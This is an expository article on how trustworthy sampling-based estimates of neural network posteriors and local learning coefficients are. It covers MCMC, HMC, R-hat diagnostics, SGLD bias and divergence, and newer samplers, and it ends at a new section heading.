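# How trustworthy are sampling-based estimates of neural network posteriors and learning coefficients?

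## What is being sampled, and what would make the sample trustworthy?

Sampling a neural network means drawing many random settings of its parameters, whereas ordinary training produces one. Some researchers average the sampled networks' predictions, hoping to improve accuracy and to get stated confidences that match how often the predictions are right. Others use the samples to measure the shape of the loss around one trained network, which they treat as evidence about the structure the network has learned. Both uses depend on the sampling algorithm, or sampler, drawing from a particular probability distribution. Nobody can check this directly for a network with millions of parameters.

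The trustworthiness of a sampling-based estimate depends on whether the sampler draws from the distribution its user specified, whether that distribution is a good one to average over, and whether the conclusion would still hold if the sample were bad. Evidence about one of these points settles little about the other two.

### The posterior and the average over it

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The weights, collected into one vector w, are the parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data D. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers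 that loss, and repeats. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains SGD for newcomers.

Bayesian inference puts a distribution in place of the single answer. It starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, most often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

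p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Training and the posterior have a close connection. Take minus the logarithm of the numerator and call it U(w), the energy:

U(w) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w)

Here the sum runs over the n training examples, with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) points out that dividing U by n gives the ordinary training loss plus a penalty from the prior. Low loss therefore means high posterior density. But the probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a large region of moderate loss can have more probability than a small region of very low loss. SGD looks for a point of low loss, while a correct sampler spends time in each region in proportion to its probability.

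To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian averages over every possible network, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

No formula solves this integral for a neural network, because w enters the likelihood through layers of nonlinear functions. Computing it on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a toy network of a hundred weights. The constant p(D) is an integral over all weights, so we can't compute the height of the posterior even at a single point, only ratios of heights. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) names this constant as the key obstacle.

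To approximate the integral, we can draw S weight vectors from the posterior, run the new input through each network, and average the S predicted probabilities. If three sampled networks give "cat" the probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is 0.68, so the prediction is less certain because the networks disagree.

A deep ensemble averages predictions in the same way, but its networks come from independent SGD runs with different random starts. This procedure doesn't ensure that networks appear in proportion to their posterior probability, and Sommer and Rügamer accept deep ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Deep ensembles are still the natural baseline for any sampler, because they take little compute and predict well.

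### Temperature

Many experiments sample from a deliberately altered posterior. The alteration has one dial, the temperature T, and two conventions for what the dial acts on. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, apply it to the whole posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

The other convention leaves the prior alone:

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

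Both conventions give the ordinary posterior at T = 1. The distribution sharpens when T is below 1 and flattens when T is above 1. Suppose one weight vector has three times the posterior density of another. Under the whole-posterior convention, T = 0.1 turns that ratio into 3¹⁰, about 59,000 to one, and T = 10 shrinks it to about 1.1 to one. As T approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the highest peaks. Some papers use the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. Raising the likelihood to the power β = 10 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times.

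*The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) reserves "cold" for the first convention and "tempered" for the second, but usage varies, and Izmailov and colleagues call it tempering when they cool the whole posterior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) describe both conventions in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* but study only the first.

For a Gaussian prior, either convention can be converted into the other. Raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian with T times the variance, as Wenzel and colleagues note. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 with a prior variance of 1 is therefore the same as cooling only the likelihood to T = 0.01 with a prior variance of 0.01. Cooling the whole posterior also tightens the prior, in this case to a tenth of its original standard deviation, so readers who compare two papers without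 checking their conventions may be comparing results for different priors.

### Markov chains and the accept-reject step

Samplers for networks nearly all build a Markov chain: a sequence of weight vectors in which each new one depends at random on the current one and on nothing earlier. A distribution is stationary for the chain if, once the current state follows it, the next state follows it too. Chandra and Simmons (2023), in *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC*, give two conditions that together make a chain settle into a chosen distribution π. The first is detailed balance, which requires equal traffic in both directions between any two states:

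π(w) P(w′ | w) = π(w′) P(w | w′)

where P(w′ | w) is the probability of moving from w to w′. The other is ergodicity, which rules out chains that cycle with a fixed period or get trapped in one part of the space.

The Metropolis correction enforces detailed balance with very little machinery. From the current w, propose a random w′, using a rule that is as likely to propose the reverse move. Accept the proposal with probability

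min(1, p(w′ | D) / p(w | D))

and otherwise stay put and count the current w again. The unknown p(D) cancels in the ratio, so the step needs only the prior and the likelihood. To see why it works, let state A have three times the posterior density of state B. The chain always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a third of the proposed moves from A to B. Being at A is three times as probable, so the traffic balances.

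A real chain starts somewhere arbitrary and has finite length. Its early states reflect the starting point more than the posterior, so users throw them away as burn-in (also called warmup). The later states still resemble their neighbours. Autocorrelation measures the resemblance: ρₜ is the correlation between states t steps apart. Correlated draws carry less information than independent ones, and the effective sample size says how much less. For a chain of N draws it is

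N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ)

with the sum over all lags t from 1 upwards. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two and so on, the sum is 9, and a thousand draws are worth about 53 independent ones. The figure belongs to one quantity at a time. The same chain can have a large effective sample size for a predicted probability and a tiny one for a particular weight.

Mixing is how quickly a chain's position stops depending on its start and the chain visits all regions in the right proportions. Random proposals mix badly in many dimensions because short steps wander back and forth, and the sampler rejects most long steps because they land somewhere improbable.

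### How HMC uses gradients

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves that the accept-reject step will still accept. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a landscape. The puck's position is w and the height of the ground is the energy U(w), so the probable regions are valleys. Each iteration gives the puck a fresh random momentum m, drawn from a Gaussian, and then simulates its slide in small "leapfrog" steps of size ε:

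m ← m − (ε/2) ∇U(w), then w ← w + ε m, then m ← m − (ε/2) ∇U(w)

The gradient ∇U steers the puck along valleys, and the momentum carries it a long way in a consistent direction. After a fixed number of steps, the endpoint (w′, m′) becomes the proposal. With the total energy H(w, m) = U(w) + |m|²/2, the chain accepts with probability

min(1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′)))

If the frictionless motion were simulated exactly, H would stay constant and the chain would accept every proposal. Finite steps cause small errors in H, and the accept-reject step keeps those errors from distorting the stationary distribution. In one of Neal's two-variable examples, H is 0.41 too high after 25 leapfrog steps, so the probability of acceptance is exp(−0.41), or 0.66. On a similar problem with two variables correlated at 0.98, HMC rejected 9% of its proposals and crossed much of the distribution in one iteration.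 Random proposals of comparable step size were rejected 37% of the time and moved much less far in the same number of steps.

Each leapfrog step needs the gradient ∇U over the full data set, and Izmailov and colleagues report that one HMC sample from a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Samplers that need less computation, above all stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), calculate gradients on small batches, add Gaussian noise and drop the accept-reject step.

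### Comparing chains with R-hat

Since no one knows the true posterior, the standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and ask whether they agree. R-hat turns this into a number. Take M chains of N draws each and pick one quantity to follow, such as a weight or a predicted probability. Let W be the average of the variances within each chain, and b the variance of the M chain means. Then, in the form given by Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*,

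V = ((N − 1)/N) W + b  and  R-hat = √(V / W)

V estimates the variance of the whole distribution from all the chains together. If all the chains have sampled the same region, V and W are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1.

Suppose two chains of 1,000 draws each have variance 1, and one hovers around 0 while the other hovers around 2. Either chain would look fine alone. The overall mean is 1, so b = (0 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 2, V = 0.999 + 2 = 2.999, and R-hat is 1.73. If the means were only 0.1 apart, R-hat would be 1.002. The older rule of thumb accepted anything under 1.1, which in this example allows a gap of up to 0.65 standard deviations between the means. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.01, which reduces the allowed gap to about 0.2. They also recommend at least four chains and a total effective sample size above 400, and they split each chain in half before comparing,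 so that a slow drift within a chain shows up as a difference between its halves.

The formula for R-hat differs between papers. Izmailov and colleagues omit the square root and add terms for small samples. Under their definition, the two chains centred on 0 and 2 would have an R-hat of 4.0. For three long chains, a value of 1.1 under their definition corresponds to roughly 1.04 under that of Vehtari and colleagues.

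An R-hat near 1 is weak evidence that the chains have converged. The traditional statistic compares the chains' means, so it missed a simulated case in which one of four chains had a third of the others' variance. Vehtari and colleagues fix this by also computing R-hat on each draw's distance from the median. No version of R-hat can detect a region that every chain has missed. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, observe that the fear of such a region can justify adding computation indefinitely. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling, concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a high-dimensional network with a realistic amount of computation.

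### Different weights, same function

Chains can also disagree harmlessly, by settling on different weights that compute the same function. In a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, f(x) = a tanh(b x), the weights a = 2, b = 3 and the weights a = −2, b = −3 compute the same function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives both settings the same density, so the posterior has two identical peaks. In a wider network, swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the function unchanged. A single hidden layer of ten tanh units therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent copies of every generic setting. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, list these symmetries among the reasons chains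 on networks get stuck and fail to converge.

This is the difference between weight space, where each point is a setting of the parameters, and function space, where each point is an input-output function. Let one chain stay near (2, 3) and another near (−2, −3), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first weight. R-hat for that weight is about 5.7. For the network's output at any given input it can be close to 1. (Averaging the weights themselves, by contrast, would give a = b = 0 and a network that outputs zero everywhere, which is why the Bayesian model average works on predictions.)

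Sommer and Rügamer call weight-space diagnostics uninformative for networks with such redundancy, and warn that function-space measures can make networks look more alike than they are. Networks that agree on the tested inputs may still differ on others.

### What the sample is for

How good a sample has to be depends on its use, and for networks there are three main ones.

The most demanding goal is to describe the full distribution over weights, including how much posterior probability lies in one region compared with another and how two weights vary together. For this, the chain has to visit every relevant region in the right proportion. It can skip symmetric copies of a region, since exploring one copy thoroughly in effect explores them all, but it cannot skip regions that compute different functions.

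Averaged predictions require less from the sample. Margossian and Gelman argue that the aim of a Bayesian neural network is accurate, well-calibrated predictions, so we need to summarise the posterior of the predictions. Papamarkou and colleagues got highly accurate predictions on small classification problems from chains that clearly had not converged in weight space. This is useful to someone who wants a classifier, but it does not show that the chains computed the Bayesian model average. Izmailov and colleagues stress that a method can score well on a benchmark while approximating that average badly. High accuracy is therefore not enough for a researcher asking whether Bayesian averaging itself beats SGD, who needs the average to be right.

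The third use is estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how fast the volume of almost equally good parameters around a trained network shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. Researchers deliberately keep the chain near that network, because good mixing over the whole posterior would spoil the estimate by including samples from around other solutions. The chain needs to sample the network's neighbourhood accurately, including directions in which the loss barely rises.

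### Three ways for the estimate to be wrong

Let f be the quantity of interest, p the target distribution and π the distribution the chain converges to. The average of f over a finite run differs from its mean under p for three reasons.

- **A biased stationary distribution.** π differs from p. Wenzel and colleagues name two causes in samplers that use batches: the noise in batch gradients, and the use of finite steps to follow a continuous path. Izmailov and colleagues add the missing accept-reject step, which would otherwise correct for step size.
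- **A chain that has not converged.** The run still reflects its starting point, or it has explored one region and missed others.
- **Too few draws.** The chain is in the right place, but the average is noisy because the effective sample size is small.

For a sampler with the correct stationary distribution, Margossian and Gelman split the expected squared error into a squared bias, which comes from the start, and a variance, which comes from the finite number of draws. When π and p differ, the bias has a second part, and the whole error becomes

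(start bias + stationary bias)² + variance

A longer burn-in reduces the start bias, and more draws reduce the variance. Neither reduces the stationary bias, which is the gap between the average of f under π and under p. Suppose the true posterior average of some predicted probability is 0.70, the sampler's long-run average is 0.75, and the probability varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2. Increasing the number of effective draws from a hundred to ten thousand reduces the random error from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the stationary bias remains 0.05.

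The number of draws is often the least important concern. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model of an influenza outbreak at a boarding school and estimated the recovery time. Five runs of 4,000 draws all gave a median of 1.85 days. Five runs of only 40 draws gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86 days, which are just as useful to a doctor. But R-hat computed from the 40 draws ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, which was too unstable to confirm that the estimates were good enough, so checking an estimate can take more draws than making it.

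Researchers disagree about which error matters most for networks. Izmailov and colleagues call batch-based samplers fundamentally biased. Sommer and Rügamer reply that with small enough steps, the bias from step size is usually minor compared with the error from poor starting points and too few draws. They add that in high dimensions, insisting on the accept-reject step lowers acceptance so much that the step does more harm than the bias it corrects. Their argument is mainly about prediction, where averaging may cancel out a slight distortion. But an LLC estimate is computed from the loss values along the chain, so any systematic excess in those values carries over directly to the estimate. R-hat would not reveal this error, because several chains from the same biased sampler can agree perfectly while all converging to the same wrong distribution.

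## Does stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics sample from the posterior?

SGLD samples from the posterior only in the limit as the step size shrinks towards zero, and only if the gradients don't grow too fast far from the minimum. Researchers who run SGLD on neural networks usually keep the step size constant, and for at least one family of deep networks the condition on the gradients provably fails. The samples then come from some other distribution, or the chain has no stationary distribution. In simple cases we can calculate how large the error is.

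### From a diffusion to an update rule

SGLD approximates a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion. A particle at w drifts towards lower energy U(w) while random kicks push it about:

dw = −½ ∇U(w) dt + dB

Here B is Brownian motion, which over a time ε adds a Gaussian displacement with variance ε in each direction. The posterior density p, proportional to exp(−U), is stationary for this process, meaning that particles that start with density p keep that density. In one dimension, the drift carries probability at a rate −½ p U′, which equals ½ p′ because p′ = −U′p. Diffusion carries probability from high density to low density at a rate −½ p′, so the two flows cancel everywhere.

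A computer has to move in finite steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, holds the gradient fixed for a time ε, moves, and recomputes it:

w ← w − (ε/2) ∇U(w) + √ε z

where z is a standard Gaussian vector. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. HMC with a single leapfrog step of size √ε proposes exactly the same move, but then accepts or rejects it. The unadjusted version accepts everything, so the error from holding the gradient fixed stays in the samples.

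Each step still needs a gradient over all n training examples. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with an estimate from a random batch of m examples:

∇Û(w) = −∇ log p(w) − (n/m) Σ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The sum runs over the batch, and the factor n/m scales it up to the size of the full data set. SGLD is the Langevin update with ∇Û in place of ∇U. Without the added noise z, it would be ordinary SGD on the energy.

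### Why the step size should shrink

Each SGLD step adds Gaussian noise with variance ε, and estimating the gradient from a batch adds more noise. If the batch gradient has variance s², it contributes variance ε²s²/4 to the step, because the update multiplies the gradient by ε/2. Halving ε therefore halves the variance of the injected noise but quarters that of the batch noise. With small enough steps, the injected noise dominates and the update behaves like the full-data Langevin algorithm. The error from using finite steps also vanishes as ε shrinks, which is why Welling and Teh dropped the accept-reject step.

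Their step sizes εₜ fall over time so that the sum of all εₜ is infinite but the sum of all εₜ² is finite. The infinite sum lets the chain travel as far as necessary, and the finite sum limits the accumulated batch noise. They tested the method on a two-parameter model with 100 data points, using one data point per batch and 10,000 passes through the data, while the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples reproduced a posterior with two peaks very accurately.

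Small steps also mean slow mixing. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) report in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that the best possible step-size schedule converges as t^(−1/3) after t steps, while ordinary Monte Carlo error falls as t^(−1/2). A tenfold gain in accuracy therefore takes a thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times as many for ordinary Monte Carlo. Welling and Teh suggested that users could stop shrinking the step once it was small enough for the rejection rate to be negligible. Most applications now use a constant step from the start.

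### A constant step on a Gaussian

Suppose we want the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 and have n = 1,000 data points and a flat prior. The posterior for the mean is Gaussian with precision a = 1,000, which is the reciprocal of its variance. Measure w from the posterior's centre, so that ∇U(w) = aw, and write ξ for the batch noise. One SGLD step is

w ← (1 − εa/2) w + (ε/2) ξ + √ε z

Once the chain has settled, its variance v is the same before and after a step:

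v = (1 − εa/2)² v + ε²s²/4 + ε

Solving for v gives

v = (1 + εs²/4) / (a(1 − εa/4))

The true posterior variance is 1/a. Batch noise adds the extra term in the numerator, and the finite step adds the one in the denominator. In this example, one data point's gradient has variance 1, so a batch of 10 gives s² = n²/m = 100,000. With ε = 0.0001, the finite step inflates the variance by 2.6%, while batch noise multiplies it by 3.5. Together they make the chain's variance about 3.6 times the true variance.

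This is a stationary bias, so extra draws won't reduce it. The centre of the distribution is still right, and a prediction that depends mainly on the mean may hardly change. But an LLC estimate is based on the same kind of average as the average energy above the minimum, av/2, which is 1.8 here when it should be 0.5.

Reducing ε to 0.00001 lowers the variance to 1.25 times the true value, but it also raises the correlation between successive draws from 0.95 to 0.995, so an independent draw takes about 400 steps instead of 39. Getting within 1% of the true variance requires an ε of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and each independent draw then takes about 10,100 steps, or 101,000 single-example gradients. Full-data steps reach the same accuracy with ε = 0.00004 and 99 steps per independent draw, or 99,000 single-example gradients, so using batches saves no computation.

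We should expect this result whenever there is plenty of data and the model is well behaved, because the posterior precision is then roughly n times the variance of a single example's gradient, which makes s²/a about n/m. Batch noise therefore reduces the usable step size by about the same factor as batching reduces the computation per step. Welling and Teh similarly estimated that the chain needs on the order of n/m steps to cross the posterior, and they conceded that the method was not a complete solution.

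### When SGLD behaves like SGD

Practitioners usually set the step size in proportion to 1/n, which in the example means ε = 0.1/n. As the data set grows, the posterior variance falls as 1/n, but the chain's variance levels off near 0.0026. With a million data points, the chain's variance is more than 2,500 times too large. This happens because the batch noise is much larger than the injected noise, which was supposed to make the algorithm a sampler. The variance levels off at the same value if we delete the injected noise, which turns SGLD into SGD.

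Brosse and colleagues prove that this also happens in higher dimensions if the energy is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl that curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. With steps proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, the full-data Langevin algorithm approaches the posterior as n grows, while SGLD stays a fixed distance from it and close to the stationary distribution of SGD. They checked this on a two-parameter logistic regression with between 100 and 100,000 data points. The distance from the average sample to the posterior's peak fell as 1/n for the full-data algorithm but flattened out for SGLD and SGD.

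The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks because their energy isn't convex. But batch noise is unlikely to become harmless on a surface that is harder to sample.

One remedy is a control variate, a correction that cancels most of the noise. The sampler stores each example's gradient at a fixed reference point near the peak and uses batches only to estimate how the gradients have changed since then. In the Gaussian mean example, every data point's gradient changes by the same amount, so the batch noise disappears. Brosse and colleagues show that this version approaches the posterior about as well as the full-data algorithm, with far less computation per step. But it needs a good reference point, which a chain that moves between distant solutions of a neural network doesn't have. LLC chains stay near one trained network, but their use isn't covered by the guarantee, which assumes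 convexity. A simpler remedy is to use smaller steps, larger batches or both, but the total computation then grows in proportion to n.

### Batches inside HMC

HMC moves further than SGLD in each iteration, but Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that running it on batches destroys what makes it efficient. If one batch supplies the gradients for a whole trajectory, the trajectory follows that batch's landscape, whose lowest point is in the wrong place. Finer leapfrog steps only trace the wrong path more precisely. Betancourt's example has 500 data points with standard deviation 2. The posterior for their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.09, but the lowest point for a batch of 10 is typically about 0.6, or seven posterior standard deviations, from the full data's lowest point. The trajectories resembled the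 correct ones only when each batch held half of the data.

Drawing a fresh batch at every leapfrog step helps a little, because some of the errors cancel. They cancel completely only if the batch gradients along the trajectory average to the full gradient. The sampler can guarantee that only by using every batch equally often, which takes as much computation as using the full data.

The problem gets worse with dimension. Betancourt ran HMC with one batch per trajectory on Gaussian posteriors of increasing dimension and computed how often an accept-reject step using the full data would have accepted the results. The acceptance rate collapsed as the dimension grew, even with steps a fifth of the usual size, while HMC on the full data kept a high acceptance rate.

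One way round this is stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), which adds friction and fresh noise to counteract the batch noise. In Betancourt's view, though, this turns HMC's long, directed trajectories back into a random walk. Dang, Quiroz and colleagues (2017), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling*, keep the long trajectories by using the same subsample for the dynamics and the acceptance probability. They report that this compares well with SGLD and SGHMC, so HMC and subsampling are not completely incompatible. But the method relies on control variates, and its limits depend on how good they are.

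### Why a chain can run away

So far the chain has at least settled into some distribution. On the Gaussian it does so whenever εa is below 4. Now take the log density −aw⁴, so that U = aw⁴. This has a degenerate minimum, since its curvature at zero is zero. Without noise, the update is

w ← w − (ε/2) · 4aw³ = w(1 − 2εaw²)

Once w² exceeds 1/(εa), the bracket is below −1. Each step then overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, where the gradient is steeper. With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is |w| = 10. A chain at 11 moves to −15.6, then to 60.6, −4,390 and 1.7 billion. Reducing the step size moves the threshold outwards but does not remove it.

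How much this matters depends on whether the chain reaches 10. In this example, almost all of the probability lies between −2 and 2, and the injected noise moves the chain by about 0.1 per step, so a chain that starts near zero could run for any practical length of time without getting that far. Its samples would be good even though it has no stationary distribution. A network with millions of weights may have much less margin, because some directions are far steeper than others and one unusual batch can move the chain a long way.

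Mathematicians have known about the problem since at least 1996, when Roberts and Tweedie showed that the unadjusted Langevin algorithm fails to converge for a class of densities whose logarithm is a polynomial with degenerate critical points. Mattingly, Stuart and Higham later studied a case equivalent to U = w⁴/2 and found that, for any fixed step size, the chain has a positive probability of staying forever above a bound that doubles with every step.

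Shrinking the step does not stop expected values from diverging if the drift grows like w raised to a power greater than one. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, show that when a fixed stretch of time is simulated with smaller and smaller steps, the expected size of the simulated value goes to infinity, although the true expectation is finite. Extremely rare paths cause this divergence. Their probability shrinks roughly exponentially as the steps get finer, but their size grows as an exponential of an exponential, so they dominate the average.

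This theorem matters less for actual simulations, because any single simulated path still converges to the true one over a finite time. *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) proves that averages over simulated paths also converge with probability one for a broad class of such equations, since a simulation will almost never include the paths that make the exact expectation diverge.

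Yet the trouble can show up at ordinary step sizes. Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated an equation with a cubic drift and noise proportional to the current value, using 1,000 steps and 100,000 paths, ten times at each noise level. At the lowest noise level, the estimates of the second moment were within about 4% of the true value of 0.47. At three times that noise level, the true value was 1.54. Five of the ten runs ended in numerical overflow. The other five looked stable and agreed with one another, but their estimates, between 0.51 and 0.55, were only about a third of the true value.

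### The gap in the theory for deep networks

Most theorems that guarantee convergence for SGLD assume a global Lipschitz condition: there is a constant L such that

|∇U(w) − ∇U(w′)| ≤ L |w − w′|

for every pair of points. This limits the gradient to linear growth. The Gaussian satisfies it with L = a. The quartic doesn't, because the slope of its gradient is 12aw², which has no upper bound.

Deep linear networks fail in the same way. The smallest has two layers of one weight each, so f(x) = w₂w₁x. If the target is zero and the input is 1, the squared error is w₁²w₂². Along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = w, this is w⁴, the same loss as in the runaway example. More generally, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) prove in *From Global to Local* that the loss of an N-layer deep linear network on a regression task is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. With ten layers, the gradient can grow as the nineteenth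 power of the distance from the origin.

Some theorems use the more flexible assumption that there is a function V(w) whose second derivatives are bounded everywhere and which, multiplied by some constant, exceeds the squared gradient of U. But bounded second derivatives mean that V grows at most quadratically, so the gradient of U can again grow at most linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this condition too.

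Their argument needs two qualifications. First, they summarise Hutzenthaler and colleagues as proving divergence for any growth faster than linear, but the theorem requires growth by some power above one, so it doesn't cover a drift like w log |w|. Polynomial losses whose gradients grow faster than linearly do meet the condition. Second, degeneracy and fast growth are separate properties. The energy w⁴/(1 + w²) is as flat at zero as w⁴, but its gradient grows only linearly, while w² + w⁴ has ordinary curvature at zero and a cubic gradient far away. Fast growth causes the divergence, though in deep linear networks multiplying the layers together produces both fast growth and degeneracy.

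SGLD can work even when a theorem's assumptions fail. With the right step size, it often recovers LLC values close to the known ones for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining this success an open theoretical problem. The Gaussian pull that holds an LLC chain near the trained network doesn't explain it, because that pull grows only linearly with distance and can't offset the overshoot from a cubic gradient. It might be possible to prove a theorem for a bounded region, but these chains have no hard boundary. They seem to stay stable because they rarely stray far enough to diverge, and nobody has yet worked out when that will hold.

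### Preconditioning

A single step size works badly for a neural network because the posterior is much narrower in some directions than in others. Suppose it has precision 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. With ε = 0.001, the sampler produces an independent draw every 3 steps in the narrow direction and every 4,000 steps in the wide one. A step size large enough to sample the wide direction quickly would make the sampler diverge in the narrow one.

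Preconditioning gives each direction its own step size through a matrix M. Welling and Teh already included it in their original paper:

w ← w − (ε/2) M ∇Û(w) + √ε M^(1/2) z

Scaling the noise by the square root of M preserves the target as long as M is constant. The RMSProp version, borrowed from the optimiser of that name, uses a diagonal M. It divides each weight's step size by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared batch gradients. On the Gaussian above, the typical gradient grows with the square root of the precision, so RMSProp narrows the thousandfold difference between the directions to about thirtyfold.

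RMSProp also limits how far a large gradient can move the weights in one step. If the running average gives the newest squared gradient a weight of 1%, and the sampler updates the average before dividing by its square root, then no gradient can exceed 10 after the division. The drift in one step is then at most 5ε per weight. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks with about 10 million parameters, plain SGLD reached an average LLC error near zero at some step sizes, but many of its runs at those step sizes failed numerically. RMSProp gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes.

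The sampler is still not exact, because batch noise inflates the variance and RMSProp adds its own error as M changes along the chain. A correct algorithm would add a term for the derivative of M to the drift. Samplers for large networks usually omit this term because it requires too much computation, as Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* In one dimension, if M depends only on the current position and the steps are tiny, the chain without this term settles into a density proportional to p(w)/M(w). It spends twice as long as it should in a region where M is half as large, which for RMSProp is a region with steep gradients. A slow running average keeps M nearly constant over a small neighbourhood, which reduces the error more for a local chain than for one that crosses the whole posterior.

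### Steps of fixed length

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, attack batch noise at its source. In their sampler, every weight moves by exactly +√ε or −√ε at every step. The gradient only changes the odds. If g is the batch estimate of −∇U for one weight, the probability of moving up is

½ + (√ε/4) g

The average move is (ε/2) g, as in SGLD, but every move has squared length ε, whatever the batch. Batch noise can still create false correlations between different weights, but it no longer inflates each weight's own random movement.

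On the one-dimensional Gaussian, the variance would then be exactly 1/a. But a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so g must stay between −2/√ε and 2/√ε. In the example with ε = 0.0001, this limit is 200, while the batch noise has a standard deviation of 316. Mensch and colleagues clip gradients that exceed the limit and acknowledge that this can introduce a bias. If the batch noise is Gaussian, clipping would affect more than half of the steps here, and the variance would be roughly 2.1 times the true one, which is closer than SGLD's 3.6 times but still far off. At ε = 0.00001, the ratios are about 1.05 with clipping and 1.25 for SGLD.

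Their experiments show a similar pattern. They tested both samplers on a 20-parameter linear regression with a known posterior and measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With batches of 64 and the larger of two initial step sizes, the divergence from the posterior was 0.84 for SGLD and 0.17 for the lattice sampler. With large batches and small steps, both samplers were as close to the posterior as the number of samples allowed.

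Their results on a logistic regression with 31 parameters are mixed, although they describe the lattice sampler as consistently better. With one or two examples per batch and the largest steps, SGLD broke down completely, while the lattice sampler stayed finite but was still far from the reference. At the middle step size, SGLD was more accurate than the lattice sampler for every batch size from 8 to 64. A version of SGLD that clips large gradients did nearly as well as the lattice sampler on this problem. The closest they came to a large network was a small two-layer classifier on fixed features from a language model, where they measured only prediction quality. So there is evidence that the lattice sampler is more stable with small batches, but little evidence about how well it samples the weights of a whole network.

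### Using batch noise as the only noise

In microcanonical Langevin dynamics, the sampler moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. With exact gradients, adding equal noise in every direction leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, however strong the noise. Sommer and colleagues therefore reasoned that batch noise might replace injected noise altogether.

Sampling from the posterior with batch gradients can work if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions. Real batch noise isn't, and uneven noise provably shifts the stationary distribution. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal variances, a new sampler scored 0.003 on a measure of squared bias with even noise and 0.245 when the noise differed between coordinates. SGLD scored 0.184 in the second case. Rescaling each coordinate by a running estimate of its noise lowered the new sampler's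 score to 0.038. On a curved, banana-shaped target with correlated noise, however, the rescaled sampler scored 0.070 and SGLD 0.074, a difference within the statistical error.

On a larger network, an image classifier with 428,000 parameters, the sampler diverged at fixed step sizes even with rescaling. Exact microcanonical motion conserves energy, so any change in energy during a step measures the numerical error. Sommer and colleagues stopped the divergence by using this error to adjust the step size and undoing any step whose energy error falls in roughly the worst 2%. Undoing steps this way resembles HMC's accept-reject step, but it uses a fixed cut-off instead of an acceptance probability and doesn't enforce detailed balance, so it doesn't correct the sampled distribution.

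With both changes, the sampler worked on networks of up to 22 million parameters. An ensemble of its chains classified 91.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as a variant of SGLD that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, and more than the 90.0% for a deep ensemble. On small regression networks, it closed the gap to full-data sampling on two of the three data sets. On the third, the full-data sampler still gave the test data a clearly higher probability, although the authors report that the gap was closed without noting this exception. They acknowledge that a bias remains, because the rescaling treats each weight separately and relies on estimates.

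## Do chains mix on neural network posteriors?

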